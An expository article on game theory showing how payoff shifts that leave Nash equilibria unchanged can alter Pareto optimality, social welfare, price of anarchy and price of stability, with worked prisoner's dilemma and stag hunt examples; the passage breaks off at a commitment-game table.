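# Measuring the efficiency of equilibria when payoffs are shifted: social welfare, price of anarchy and price of stability

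## Equilibria and payoff changes that leave incentives alone

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Its central prediction is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can be a poor outcome, since every participant may prefer another result that self-interest keeps them from reaching. Economists and computer scientists therefore have several ways to judge how good an equilibrium is, including Pareto optimality, social welfare, the price of anarchy and the price of stability.

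Whether a player wants to switch strategies depends only on differences between that player's payoffs. Adding an amount that the player cannot influence leaves those differences, and therefore the equilibria, unchanged. It does change the payoffs that players receive at the equilibria, so it may change any of the four judgments of their efficiency. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) showed that suitably chosen amounts can make a game's equilibria coincide with its Pareto optimal outcomes. The same question arises for social welfare, the price of anarchy and the price of stability, and the answer depends on which amounts are added.

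### Games and equilibria

A finite game consists of a list of players, a list of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. A strategy profile s is one such combination, with one strategy for each player. We write s as (s_i, s_-i), where s_i is player i's strategy and s_-i lists the other players' strategies. Player i's payoff at s is u_i(s).

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small example. Each of two players either cooperates (C) or defects (D), and the first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

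| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers follow a simple rule. Each player starts with 1, loses 1 by cooperating, and receives 2 if the other player cooperates.

A pure Nash equilibrium is a profile at which no player can get a higher payoff by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who switches from C to D gains 1 whatever the other does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0), so (D,D) is the only equilibrium. Candogan and colleagues use the term "pairwise comparison" for such a difference in a player's payoff between two profiles that differ only in that player's strategy. A profile is an equilibrium if no pairwise comparison with it shows a gain from switching.

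Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's strategies, and a mixed Nash equilibrium is a set of these distributions, one per player, from which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own. Every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixing is allowed. Candogan and colleagues illustrate several of their ideas with the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Both get 0 if they go to different places, and the payoffs are 3,2 at (O,O) and 2,3 at (F,F). Both (O,O) and (F,F) are pure equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which player 1 chooses O with probability 3/5 and player 2 chooses O with probability 2/5. Player 1 then expects 3 × 2/5 = 6/5 from O and 2 × 3/5 = 6/5 from F, so has no reason to prefer either. The prisoner's dilemma has no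 additional mixed equilibrium, because D gives a player 1 more than C against any mixture.

Two looser equilibrium concepts allow the players' choices to depend on one another. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a profile from a distribution that everyone knows and privately recommends to each player their part of it. No player expects to gain by deviating after hearing their recommendation. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player decides whether to follow the mediator before hearing the recommendation. Both concepts allow at least as many outcomes as Nash equilibrium does. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is still the only outcome, because a player who ignores the mediator and always defects gains 1 every time the recommendation would have been C, so no equilibrium distribution can recommend C.

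### Four ways to judge an equilibrium

One profile Pareto dominates another if it gives no player less and at least one player more. A profile is Pareto optimal if no other profile dominates it. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, since mutual cooperation gives both players 2 instead of 1. The other three profiles are, including the unequal (C,D) and (D,C), because switching from any of them to another profile lowers at least one player's payoff.

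Social welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs at a profile: 4 at (C,C), 3 at (C,D) and (D,C), and 2 at (D,D). The welfare gap of an equilibrium is the highest social welfare at any profile minus the welfare at that equilibrium, which is 4 − 2 = 2 for (D,D). *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, a textbook chapter by Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), also covers an egalitarian objective, which depends only on the worst-off player.

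The price of anarchy is the best social welfare divided by the welfare at the worst equilibrium. For the prisoner's dilemma it is 4/2 = 2. When the table lists costs instead of payoffs, the price is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. Either way, the price is at least 1, and a value of 1 means that every equilibrium is as good as the optimum. Roughgarden and Tardos always put the equilibrium in the numerator, so their prices for payoff games are the reciprocals of these (1/2 instead of 2). They also require the objective to be nonnegative at every outcome, which matters once anything is subtracted from payoffs.

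The price of stability is the same ratio at the best equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so its price of stability is also 4/2 = 2. In other games the two prices can differ greatly. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, which named the measure, describes k players who all need to connect the same two points and can use either of two links, one costing 1 and the other k. Players who use the same link split its cost equally. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays 1, and a player who switched alone to the cheap link would also pay 1, so this is an equilibrium with total cost k. Everyone using the cheap link is also an equilibrium, with total cost 1. The price of anarchy is therefore k and the price of stability is 1.

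### Payoff shifts

A payoff shift adds to player i's payoff an amount d_i(s_-i) that depends only on what the others do. The new payoff is u_i(s_i, s_-i) + d_i(s_-i). If player i considers moving from s_i to t_i, the gain in the new game is

[u_i(t_i, s_-i) + d_i(s_-i)] − [u_i(s_i, s_-i) + d_i(s_-i)]
= u_i(t_i, s_-i) − u_i(s_i, s_-i).

The added amount appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other, and every pairwise difference stays the same. Each player therefore has the same best responses as before, and the game has the same pure Nash equilibria.

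The argument also holds for mixed strategies. When the others randomise, player i's own choice does not affect the expected value of d_i, so the shift drops out of any comparison between two strategies. In a correlated equilibrium, a recommendation carries information about what the others will do, so the shift a player expects may differ from one recommendation to the next. But after any given recommendation, the player compares two strategies against the same distribution of the others' play, and the shift cancels term by term in the expectation. A distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by ignoring the mediator altogether, and this gain is also an average of pairwise comparisons in which the shift cancels. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023), in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, prove all of these cases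 together in a few lines.

*Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) lists other models that don't assume players reach a Nash equilibrium, but whose predictions also stay the same after a payoff shift: rationalizability, which keeps the strategies that survive repeated reasoning about what a rational opponent could do; level-k reasoning, in which players think only a few steps ahead; and logit quantal response, in which players make mistakes, but make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff.

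Conversely, if two games have identical pairwise comparisons, then the difference between player i's payoffs in the two games does not change when player i changes strategy, so it depends only on s_-i. Two games therefore share all their pairwise comparisons exactly when they differ by a payoff shift. Candogan and colleagues call such games strategically equivalent, and their decomposition of games, of which the shift is one component, builds on this equivalence. Some authors also count games that differ by a rescaling as strategically equivalent.

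A shift still changes the payoffs. Candogan and colleagues add 1 to player 1's payoff in the battle of the sexes whenever player 2 chooses O. All three equilibria remain, and the mixed one keeps the same probabilities. Total welfare was 5 at both (O,O) and (F,F), but the shift raises it to 6 at (O,O) and leaves it at 5 at (F,F).

The change can be much more drastic. Take the prisoner's dilemma and subtract 2 from each player's payoff whenever the opponent plays C.

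| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: D** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting now pays 1 and cooperating pays 0, whatever the other player does. The gain from defecting is exactly 1, as it was in the original game, and (D,D) is still the only equilibrium. But no cell now gives either player more than 1, and only mutual defection gives 1 to both. The outcome that both players had reason to regret is now the best outcome for each of them, because the shift removes the 2 that a player received from the other's cooperation and leaves the cost of cooperating in place. This calculation does not show whether the second table could still describe the same two people.

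Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that a shift can leave a player's equilibrium payoff unchanged and still change a payoff it is compared with, the player's security level. This is the most that the player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In one of their examples, each player has three strategies, and in the only equilibrium both players mix them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and expect 29. A player can guarantee only 28. They then add −1, 1 and 1 to each player's payoff according to which of the three strategies the opponent uses. These additions average zero at the equilibrium, so the expected payoff is still 29, but the guarantee rises to 29.

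### Kinds of payoff change

Efficiency measures respond differently to different changes, so it helps to keep four kinds apart.

A constant shift adds the same amount to a player's payoff at every profile, though the amount may differ between players. It preserves each player's ranking of all the profiles. An opponent-dependent shift adds an amount that varies with the other players' actions, and it can change these rankings. For example, player 1 preferred (C,C) to (D,D) until we subtracted 2 from the payoff whenever the opponent cooperates, which reversed that preference.

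A balanced shift is one whose amounts sum to zero over the players at every profile, so it moves payoff between players without changing the total. In a two-player game, every balanced shift is a constant transfer from one player to the other. Player 1's amount depends only on player 2's strategy, and player 2's amount depends only on player 1's. If player 2 changes strategy, player 2's own amount stays the same, so player 1's amount must also stay the same to keep the sum at zero. By the same reasoning, player 2's amount is constant. With three or more players, the amounts in a balanced shift can vary with the profile. For example, player 2 could transfer one unit of payoff to player 1 whenever player 3 cooperates. This is a payoff shift because neither player 1 nor player 2 controls whether the transfer happens, and it is balanced because player 1 gains exactly what player 2 loses.

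Rescaling, unlike a shift, multiplies all of player i's payoffs by a positive number α_i. The difference between any two of the player's payoffs is multiplied by the same factor and keeps its sign, so profitable deviations remain profitable and the equilibria do not change. Rescaling does matter in models that depend on the size of incentives. Marris and colleagues show that if no player can gain more than ε by deviating, then rescaling by α changes the bound to αε, whereas a shift leaves it at ε. Logit quantal response is sensitive in the same way, since scaling payoffs up makes mistakes rarer.

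The prisoner's dilemma under each change looks like this:

| Change | (C,C) | (C,D) | (D,C) | (D,D) | Gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 for each |
| Constant: add 1 for both players | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 for each |
| Opponent-dependent: subtract 2 if the opponent plays C | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 for each |
| Balanced: move 1 from player 2 to player 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, −1 | 2, 0 | 1 for each |
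| Rescaling: double player 1's payoffs | 4, 2 | 0, 3 | 6, 0 | 2, 1 | 2 for player 1, 1 for player 2 |

### Are there any other changes of this kind?

Tewolde and Conitzer (2024), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, proved that within a large class of payoff changes, the only ones that always leave the equilibria unchanged are positive rescalings combined with a shift that depends only on the opponents' strategies.

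The class consists of transformations called separable. They keep the same set of players (at least two) and the same finite set of strategies for each player (at least two). For every player i and every pure profile s, a transformation has a function from real numbers to real numbers that maps player i's old payoff at s to the new one. The functions may differ between players and between profiles, and they need not be continuous. For example, one payoff could be exponentiated while another is replaced by its sign. Each function may depend only on the payoff it transforms, not on another player's payoff or the same player's payoff at another profile.

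By the theorem, a separable transformation preserves the full set of Nash equilibria, including mixed ones, in every game with those players and strategies if and only if it turns u_i(s) into α_i u_i(s) + c_i(s_-i), where each player's α_i is a positive constant. These are also exactly the separable transformations that preserve every player's best responses in every game.

The proof applies the transformation to particular games. In the first, every player gets the same constant payoff at every profile. Every profile is then an equilibrium, and all of them remain equilibria only if the function applied to player i's payoff does not depend on player i's own strategy. Next, player i has arbitrary payoffs and everyone else always gets 0. The others are always playing best responses, so a profile is an equilibrium exactly when player i is too, and preserving equilibria now means preserving player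 i's best responses. Finally, an opponent randomises evenly between two strategies. If switching between two of their own strategies gains player i as much against one of the opponent's strategies as it loses against the other, player i is indifferent. The transformation preserves this indifference only if the functions stretch equal payoff differences equally, wherever they occur. An increasing function with that property is a straight line, and all of player i's lines must have the same slope α_i.

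Each condition in the theorem matters. "In every game" is one of them, since a particular game may tolerate changes that would ruin others. Tewolde and Conitzer take the same prisoner's dilemma and lower player 2's payoff at (C,D) from 3 to 1. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, even though player 2 would now rather cooperate with a cooperator. They also give an example, from earlier work by Luchuan Liu, of two payoff tables for a player with three strategies against an opponent with two:

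| Player 1's strategy | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 6 | 2, 5 |
| 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

In both tables, strategy 1 is best when the opponent plays their first strategy with probability at least 2/3, strategy 2 is best when that probability is at most 1/3, and strategy 3 is best in between. Rescaling and shifting the payoffs cannot turn one table into the other. The first and third rows are the same in both, so the factor would have to be 1 and the shift 0, but the second row differs.

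The separability requirement also excludes some transformations that preserve Nash equilibria. One procedure that Tewolde and Conitzer mention finds strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever the opponents do, and replaces their payoffs with large negative numbers. This preserves the Nash equilibria of every game, but it is not separable because it must compare payoffs across profiles to determine which ones to replace. A shift tailored to each game also falls outside the class when treated as a rule for all games. Marris and colleagues, for example, subtract from each of a player's payoffs the average over that player's own strategies, holding the others' strategies fixed. The amount subtracted depends on several entries of the payoff table, so the rule is not separable. In any single game, however, it is an ordinary payoff shift, so the cancellation shown above applies without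 the theorem.

Including mixed equilibria is just as important. Suppose that in the battle of the sexes we double player 1's payoff whenever player 2 chooses O. Player 1's best reply to each of player 2's actions stays the same, so both pure equilibria remain. But the probability of O that makes player 1 indifferent falls from 2/5 to 1/4, so the mixed equilibrium changes. Someone who cares only about pure equilibria can therefore use many more transformations than the theorem allows.

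The changes that the theorem identifies are easy to recognise. Deciding whether two arbitrary two-player games have the same Nash equilibria is co-NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Deciding whether two games differ by a rescaling and a shift only requires solving linear equations. For a shift alone, one can subtract one payoff table from the other and check that each player's difference does not vary with that player's own strategy. The prisoner's dilemma with the lowered entry fails this test because player 2's payoff has changed by −2 at (C,D) and by 0 at (C,C).

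## Testing a claim of Pareto optimality

Unlike equilibrium, Pareto optimality also depends on comparisons in which several players change strategy at once, and a payoff shift can alter these comparisons. Candogan and colleagues could therefore make a game's pure equilibria its only Pareto optimal profiles. They did this by splitting the game into parts, one of which contains everything a payoff shift can change.

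### Splitting a game into parts

Fix what the other players do, and average player i's payoff over player i's own strategies. If player i has h_i strategies, this average is

n_i(s_-i) = (1/h_i) × the sum of u_i(t_i, s_-i) over all of player i's strategies t_i.

Candogan and colleagues call these averages the nonstrategic part of the game. Subtracting them is a payoff shift. In the game that remains, each player's payoffs average zero over that player's own strategies, whatever the others do. Every game has exactly one such remainder, and two games differ by a payoff shift if and only if they have the same remainder.

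In the prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a cooperator averages (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5, and a player facing a defector averages (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

| | (C,C) | (C,D) | (D,C) | (D,D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Nonstrategic part | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Remainder | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In the remainder, defecting always yields 0.5 and cooperating always yields −0.5, so mutual defection gives both players the most they can get. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation lowers each player's payoff by 1 in the remainder and raises it by 2 in the nonstrategic part, so the dilemma comes entirely from the nonstrategic part, which we removed.

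The remainder splits further into a potential part and a harmonic part. In the potential part, whenever one player switches strategy, that player's gain equals the change in a single function of the profile, called the potential. The remainder of the prisoner's dilemma has no harmonic part, and its potential is the number of defectors, since each switch to D gains the player 1 and adds one defector. A game with no harmonic part always has a pure equilibrium, because no player can gain by switching from a profile where the potential is highest.

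In the harmonic part, the gains and losses from all the switches available at a profile sum to zero. Matching pennies is a harmonic game. Two players each show a coin, and one of them wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. At every profile, the loser would gain 2 by switching and the winner would lose 2. No player can gain by switching at a pure equilibrium, so in a harmonic game the gains and losses there can sum to zero only if no switch changes the payoff of the player making it. Almost no harmonic game meets this condition, so almost none has a pure equilibrium, but all have a mixed equilibrium in which each player plays each of their strategies with equal probability.

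The space of two-player games with two strategies per player has eight dimensions, one for each payoff. The potential part accounts for three of them, the harmonic part for one, and the nonstrategic part, which has no effect on incentives, for the other four.

However, Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues (2020) show in *Decomposition of Games* that the sizes of the parts depend on how the game is written down, so they should not be read as facts about the situation. Matching pennies has no nonstrategic part, but listing one of the first player's strategies twice creates one, because that player's average payoff becomes −1/3 against one of the opponent's strategies and 1/3 against the other. This happens even though neither player has gained a real option. Doubling the first player's payoffs leaves the equilibrium unchanged but gives the game a potential part that it did not have before. Abdou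 and colleagues handle duplicates by using weighted averages, in which the copies of a strategy share its weight. The theorem below is unaffected because it needs only payoff shifts, not this particular average.

### A shift that makes the pure equilibria Pareto optimal

The theorem is that every finite game with at least one pure equilibrium has a payoff shift after which the Pareto optimal profiles are exactly the pure equilibria. The proof constructs the shift in two steps.

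The first step shifts payoffs so that every player gets 0 at every pure equilibrium. Whenever the others' play s_-i occurs in a pure equilibrium, we subtract player i's best-reply payoff from everything player i can get against s_-i. Player i's equilibrium strategy is a best reply, so it now gets 0, and no other strategy gets more than 0 against s_-i. If s_-i occurs in several pure equilibria, the amount to subtract is still unambiguous, because player i gets the same best-reply payoff in all of them.

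Let α be 1 plus the highest payoff that any player gets anywhere in the table after the first step. The second step subtracts α from player i's payoffs wherever s_-i does not occur in any pure equilibrium, so player i gets at most −1 there.

Both subtractions depend only on what the other players do, so they don't change the equilibria. Payoffs are now at most 0, and every player gets exactly 0 at a pure equilibrium, so no profile can Pareto-dominate it.

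We still have to show that every profile that is not an equilibrium gives some player less than 0. Let s be such a profile. If the others' play s_-i occurs in no equilibrium for some player i, then player i gets at most −1. Otherwise, every player's best-reply payoff against the others' play in s is 0. Since s is not an equilibrium, some player can gain by switching, so that player gets less than 0 in s. Either way, any pure equilibrium dominates s, because it gives no player less than s does and gives some player more.

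We can also shorten the proof by subtracting from each player's payoff the most they could get against the others' play, whether or not that play occurs in an equilibrium. Each payoff then equals minus the amount the player could gain by switching, so it is 0 if the player is already choosing a best reply and negative otherwise. Everyone gets 0 exactly at the pure equilibria, so the theorem follows without the second step.

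### Two examples

In the prisoner's dilemma, (D,D) is the only equilibrium. The first step subtracts 1 from a player's payoff when the opponent defects. The highest payoff is still 3, so α is 4, and the second step subtracts 4 when the opponent cooperates.

| | (C,C) | (C,D) | (D,C) | (D,D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| After the first step | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
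| After the second step | −2, −2 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player still gains exactly 1 by defecting. But (D,D) is now the only Pareto optimal profile, whereas originally every profile except (D,D) was Pareto optimal.

The stag hunt has two pure equilibria. Two hunters each choose between stag (S) and hare (H). They can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Player 2: S | Player 2: H |
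|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: S** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: H** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both (S,S) and (H,H) are equilibria, but only (S,S) is Pareto optimal. The best reply to S yields 4 and the best reply to H yields 3, so the first step subtracts 4 when the opponent hunts stag and 3 when the opponent hunts hare. Both S and H occur in an equilibrium, so the second step changes nothing.

| | Player 2: S | Player 2: H |
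|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: S** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **Player 1: H** | −1, −3 | 0, 0 |

Each hunter was better off by 1 at (S,S) than at (H,H), and the shift removes this advantage. Both equilibria are now Pareto optimal. Game theorists often use the stag hunt to study how people settle on the better of two equilibria, but in the second table neither equilibrium is better than the other.

### What the theorem does not cover

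Candogan and colleagues state their theorem for any finite game, but it holds only if the game has a pure equilibrium. Every finite game has at least one Pareto optimal profile, such as one with the highest total payoff. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium under any shift, so its set of pure equilibria cannot equal its set of Pareto optimal profiles. The proof fails at its last step, where an equilibrium has to dominate every other profile. The theorem also fails for almost all harmonic games, because they have no pure equilibrium.

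The claim also does not extend to mixed equilibria. In the stag hunt's mixed equilibrium, each player hunts stag with probability 3/4 and, in the original game, expects 3 from either strategy. After the shift, hunting stag gives 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × (−3) = −0.75, and hunting hare gives 3/4 × (−1) + 1/4 × 0 = −0.75. Both pure equilibria give each player 0, so they Pareto-dominate the mixed one.

No other shift can rescue this mixed equilibrium. Let x_i be how much more a shift adds to player i's payoff when the opponent hunts hare than when the opponent hunts stag. Then:

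- At (S,S), player i gets 1 − x_i/4 more than at the mixed equilibrium. To stop (S,S) from dominating, x_i must be above 4 for at least one player, or exactly 4 for both.
- At (H,H), player i gets 3x_i/4 more than at the mixed equilibrium. To stop (H,H) from dominating, x_i must be below 0 for at least one player, or exactly 0 for both.

Both conditions hold only if one player's x_i is above 4 and the other's is below 0, but then one of the unequal profiles dominates the mixed equilibrium. Suppose we add 5 to player 1's payoff when player 2 hunts hare, and 1 to player 2's payoff when player 1 hunts stag. The mixed equilibrium now gives 4.25 and 3.75. (S,S) gives 4 and 5, and (H,H) gives 8 and 3, so neither dominates it. But (S,H) does, because it gives 5 and 4.

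*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) uses a notion called strategic Pareto optimality, which does not change when payoffs are shifted. Some claims about mixed equilibria therefore follow from incentives alone.

The pure equilibria, however, stay Pareto optimal after the constructed shift even when compared with mixed profiles. No payoff in the table is above 0, so no average of payoffs can be either.

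### Shifts that make an equilibrium inefficient

A shift can also turn a Pareto optimal equilibrium into a dominated one. Let s be a pure equilibrium, and let t be any profile in which at least two players choose differently from s. Every player then faces different play by the others at t than at s, so we can add a large amount to each player's payoff when the others play their part of t, without changing anyone's payoff at s. If the amount is large enough, t dominates s. In the stag hunt, if we add 2 to a player's payoff whenever the opponent hunts hare, (H,H) dominates (S,S) because each player gets 5 at (H,H) and still gets 4 at (S,S).

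If only one player chooses differently at t than at s, and that player would lose by switching, no shift can make t better for everyone. The others play the same way at s and t, so a shift adds the same amount to that player's payoff at both and the loss remains. Incentives can therefore support a claim that no single player's switch could make everyone better off, but a claim that no joint change could do so needs evidence about payoff levels.

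The same reasoning shows how large an error in the payoffs can be without overturning a claim of inefficiency. If t dominates s because each player i gets g_i more at t, a shift preserves this as long as it favours s over t by less than g_i for every player. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. If we subtract 0.5 from a player's payoff whenever the opponent cooperates, (C,C) gives each player 1.5 and still dominates (D,D). If we subtract 1, both profiles give each player 1, so (C,C) no longer dominates. Calling mutual defection inefficient therefore requires knowing the value of the other player's cooperation with an error of less than 1.

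### Changes that never alter the verdict

Replacing each player's payoff u_i with α_i u_i + c_i, where α_i is positive and c_i is constant, preserves every Pareto comparison between profiles, including mixed ones. The replacement preserves each player's ranking of the profiles, and Pareto dominance depends only on those rankings. The values of α_i and c_i can differ between players, because Pareto dominance never compares one player's payoff with another's.

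In two-player games, balanced shifts preserve Pareto comparisons because they are constant transfers. With three or more players, they may change those comparisons. Suppose that each of three players starts with 10, loses 10 by cooperating, and receives 9 for each other player who cooperates. Everyone defects in equilibrium and gets 10, although universal cooperation would give everyone 18. Now transfer 9 from player 2 to player 1 whenever player 3 cooperates. Universal cooperation then gives the players 27, 9 and 18, so player 2 prefers universal defection. If exactly two players cooperate, at least one of them gets no more than 9, and a lone cooperator gets 0. No pure profile now Pareto-dominates universal defection, even though total welfare is unchanged at every profile.

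The equilibria of strategically equivalent games thus need not be equally efficient. Strategic equivalence has several definitions. *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (2019) describes one by Moulin and Vial (1978), which requires that, against any given mixed strategy of the opponent, each player ranks their own strategies in the same order in both games. Payoff shifts preserve these rankings, so the examples above also apply to this definition.

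### Comparing equilibrium play with cautious play

Hargreaves Heap and Seven use payoff shifts to study a different Pareto comparison, between an equilibrium and the outcome when both players are cautious. A cautious player chooses a maximin strategy, which guarantees the player's security level. In a maximin profile, both players choose maximin strategies.

Their first theorem holds for any pure or mixed equilibrium of any finite two-player game. Some payoff shift leaves both players' payoffs at that equilibrium unchanged and makes them equal to the players' security levels. In the shifted game, every maximin profile gives both players at least as much as the chosen equilibrium, and at least one pure maximin profile gives them exactly as much.

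To construct the shift, let U_i be player i's payoff at the chosen equilibrium, and let b_i be a pure best reply to the opponent's equilibrium strategy. For each opponent strategy s_-i, add U_i − u_i(b_i, s_-i) to all of player i's payoffs against it. Player i can now guarantee U_i by playing b_i, which gives exactly U_i whatever the opponent does. The added amounts average zero against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, because b_i already gave U_i against it. U_i is therefore still the most player i can get against that strategy, so player i cannot guarantee more. In the prisoner's dilemma, b_i is D and U_i is 1, so this is the earlier shift, which subtracts 2 when the opponent cooperates.

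Making caution strictly better for both players takes more. Hargreaves Heap and Seven characterise exactly when a shift can turn a candidate profile m into a maximin profile that gives both players more than a chosen equilibrium. For each player i, there must be a nonnegative bonus for each opponent strategy that satisfies two conditions:

- Player i's strategy in m is a best reply to some belief about the opponent under which the expected bonus is zero.
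- The expected bonus is higher against the opponent's strategy in m than against the opponent's equilibrium strategy.

The shift makes player i's strategy in m pay a fixed amount plus a multiple of the bonus. The first condition implies that no strategy earns more than the fixed amount against that belief, so player i cannot guarantee more. The second condition implies that a large enough multiple makes m better for player i than the equilibrium.

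The prisoner's dilemma fails this test because cooperating is not a best reply to any belief. The only candidate is therefore mutual defection, which is the equilibrium it would have to improve on. In the stag hunt, the shift that gave payoffs of 5, 4 at (S,H) meets the conditions for the mixed equilibrium. S is player 1's maximin strategy and H is player 2's, and both players do better at (S,H) than in the mixed equilibrium.

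A simpler condition is enough when at least one player has three or more strategies. If both players randomise in the chosen equilibrium, some shift makes a pure maximin profile better for both than that equilibrium, by as much as one likes. If no equilibrium contains a pure strategy, a single shift can do this for all the equilibria. When both players have only two strategies, no maximin profile can be better for both than every equilibrium, whatever the payoffs.

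A shift can also reverse the ranking without changing what either player gets in equilibrium or can guarantee. Hargreaves Heap and Seven give two symmetric games that differ only by such a shift. The table lists player 1's payoffs against the opponent's strategies x, y and z.

| Player 1's strategy | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| x | 3, 12, 3 | 3, 13, 2 |
| y | 0, 11, 10 | 0, 12, 9 |
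| z | 4, 7, 6 | 4, 8, 5 |

The second game adds 1 to a player's payoff when the opponent plays y and subtracts 1 when the opponent plays z. In both games, the only equilibrium has each player mixing x, y and z with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, for an expected payoff of 5.25. The only maximin strategy is z, which guarantees 4. If both players cautiously play z, each gets more than the equilibrium payoff in the first game, where they get 6, but less in the second, where they get 5.

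These theorems show what a suitable shift can achieve, but not how often caution helps. To measure that, Hargreaves Heap and Seven counted symmetric games with three strategies in which each player ranks all nine outcomes without ties. Among the 56,000 games with at least one pure equilibrium, the maximin profile was better for both players than every pure equilibrium in 1.83%. In 54.25%, some pure equilibrium was better for both players than the maximin profile.

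## Testing a claim about total welfare

Candogan and colleagues remarked that arguments like those behind their Pareto theorem would give similar results for other efficiency measures, but they did not pursue this. For social welfare, the shift they built is already enough. But other shifts can give any profile we choose the highest welfare.

### A shift that makes the pure equilibria maximise welfare

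After that shift, every player gets 0 at every pure equilibrium. At any other profile, at least one player gets less than 0 and nobody gets more. Total welfare is therefore 0 at the pure equilibria and negative everywhere else. So in every finite game with at least one pure equilibrium, some payoff shift makes the pure equilibria exactly the profiles with the highest total welfare.

In the shorter version of the construction, each payoff is minus the amount that the player could gain by switching, so welfare is minus the sum of these possible gains. In the prisoner's dilemma, each cooperator could gain 1 by defecting, so welfare is −2 at (C,C), −1 at (C,D) and (D,C), and 0 at (D,D). *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) uses the same sum to turn the search for equilibria into a minimisation problem, since the sum is never negative and equals zero only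 at an equilibrium.

The welfare result is stronger than the Pareto result. A profile with the highest welfare is always Pareto optimal, since any profile that dominated it would have higher welfare, but a Pareto optimal profile need not have the highest welfare.

If a game has several pure equilibria, the construction gives them all the same total welfare. In the stag hunt, it changes the totals from 8 at (S,S), 6 at (H,H) and 3 at the other two profiles to 0, 0 and −4. Such ties are unusual. *No Welfare Ties Between Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria* (Nehzati, 2026) shows that in sufficiently rich classes of games with smooth payoffs and continuous ranges of strategies, distinct pure equilibria typically differ in welfare. A small change in payoffs also breaks the tie in the stag hunt. If we add 0.1 to a hunter's payoff whenever the other hunts stag, the total at (S,S) rises to 0.2 while (H,H)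 stays at 0, so only (S,S) has the highest welfare.

### Any profile can have the highest welfare

Take a game with n players, where n is at least 2, and choose any profile t, whether or not it is an equilibrium. For every player i, add a bonus M to player i's payoff whenever the others play t_-i. This is a payoff shift, because player i does not control whether the bonus arrives. Its effect on welfare depends on how many players depart from t:

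- At t itself, all n players receive the bonus, so welfare rises by nM.
- If exactly one player departs from t, only that player receives the bonus, because everyone else faces the departure. Welfare rises by M.
- If two or more players depart, everyone faces at least one departure, so nobody receives the bonus.

The shift therefore raises the welfare of profile t by at least (n − 1)M more than that of any other profile. Once (n − 1)M exceeds the original gap between t's welfare and the best welfare, t is the only welfare maximum.

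Setting M to 2 makes (C,D) the best outcome of the prisoner's dilemma. Player 1 receives 2 when player 2 defects, and player 2 receives 2 when player 1 cooperates.

| | (C,C) | (C,D) | (D,C) | (D,D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Original welfare | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Shifted payoffs | 2, 4 | 2, 5 | 3, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Shifted welfare | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Player 1 still gains 1 by switching from (C,D) to (D,D), which remains the only equilibrium. No shift can change that gain, so (C,D) can never Pareto-dominate (D,D). But (C,D) can have higher total welfare if player 2 gains more from it than player 1 loses.

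The same incentives are also compatible with any welfare gap from zero upwards. Suppose we add x, which may be negative, to a player's payoff whenever the opponent cooperates. Welfare is then 4 + 2x at (C,C), 3 + x at each of the two unequal profiles, and 2 at (D,D). The gap at the equilibrium is 2 + 2x if x is at least −1, and 0 otherwise.

The same is true of the benefit from some changes to the rules. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, compare ordinary play with a version in which player 1 first commits publicly to a strategy, possibly a mixed one. One of their examples has these payoffs:

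| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | 3, 3 | 10, 1 |
| **Player 1: bottom** | 1, 8 | 9, 9 |

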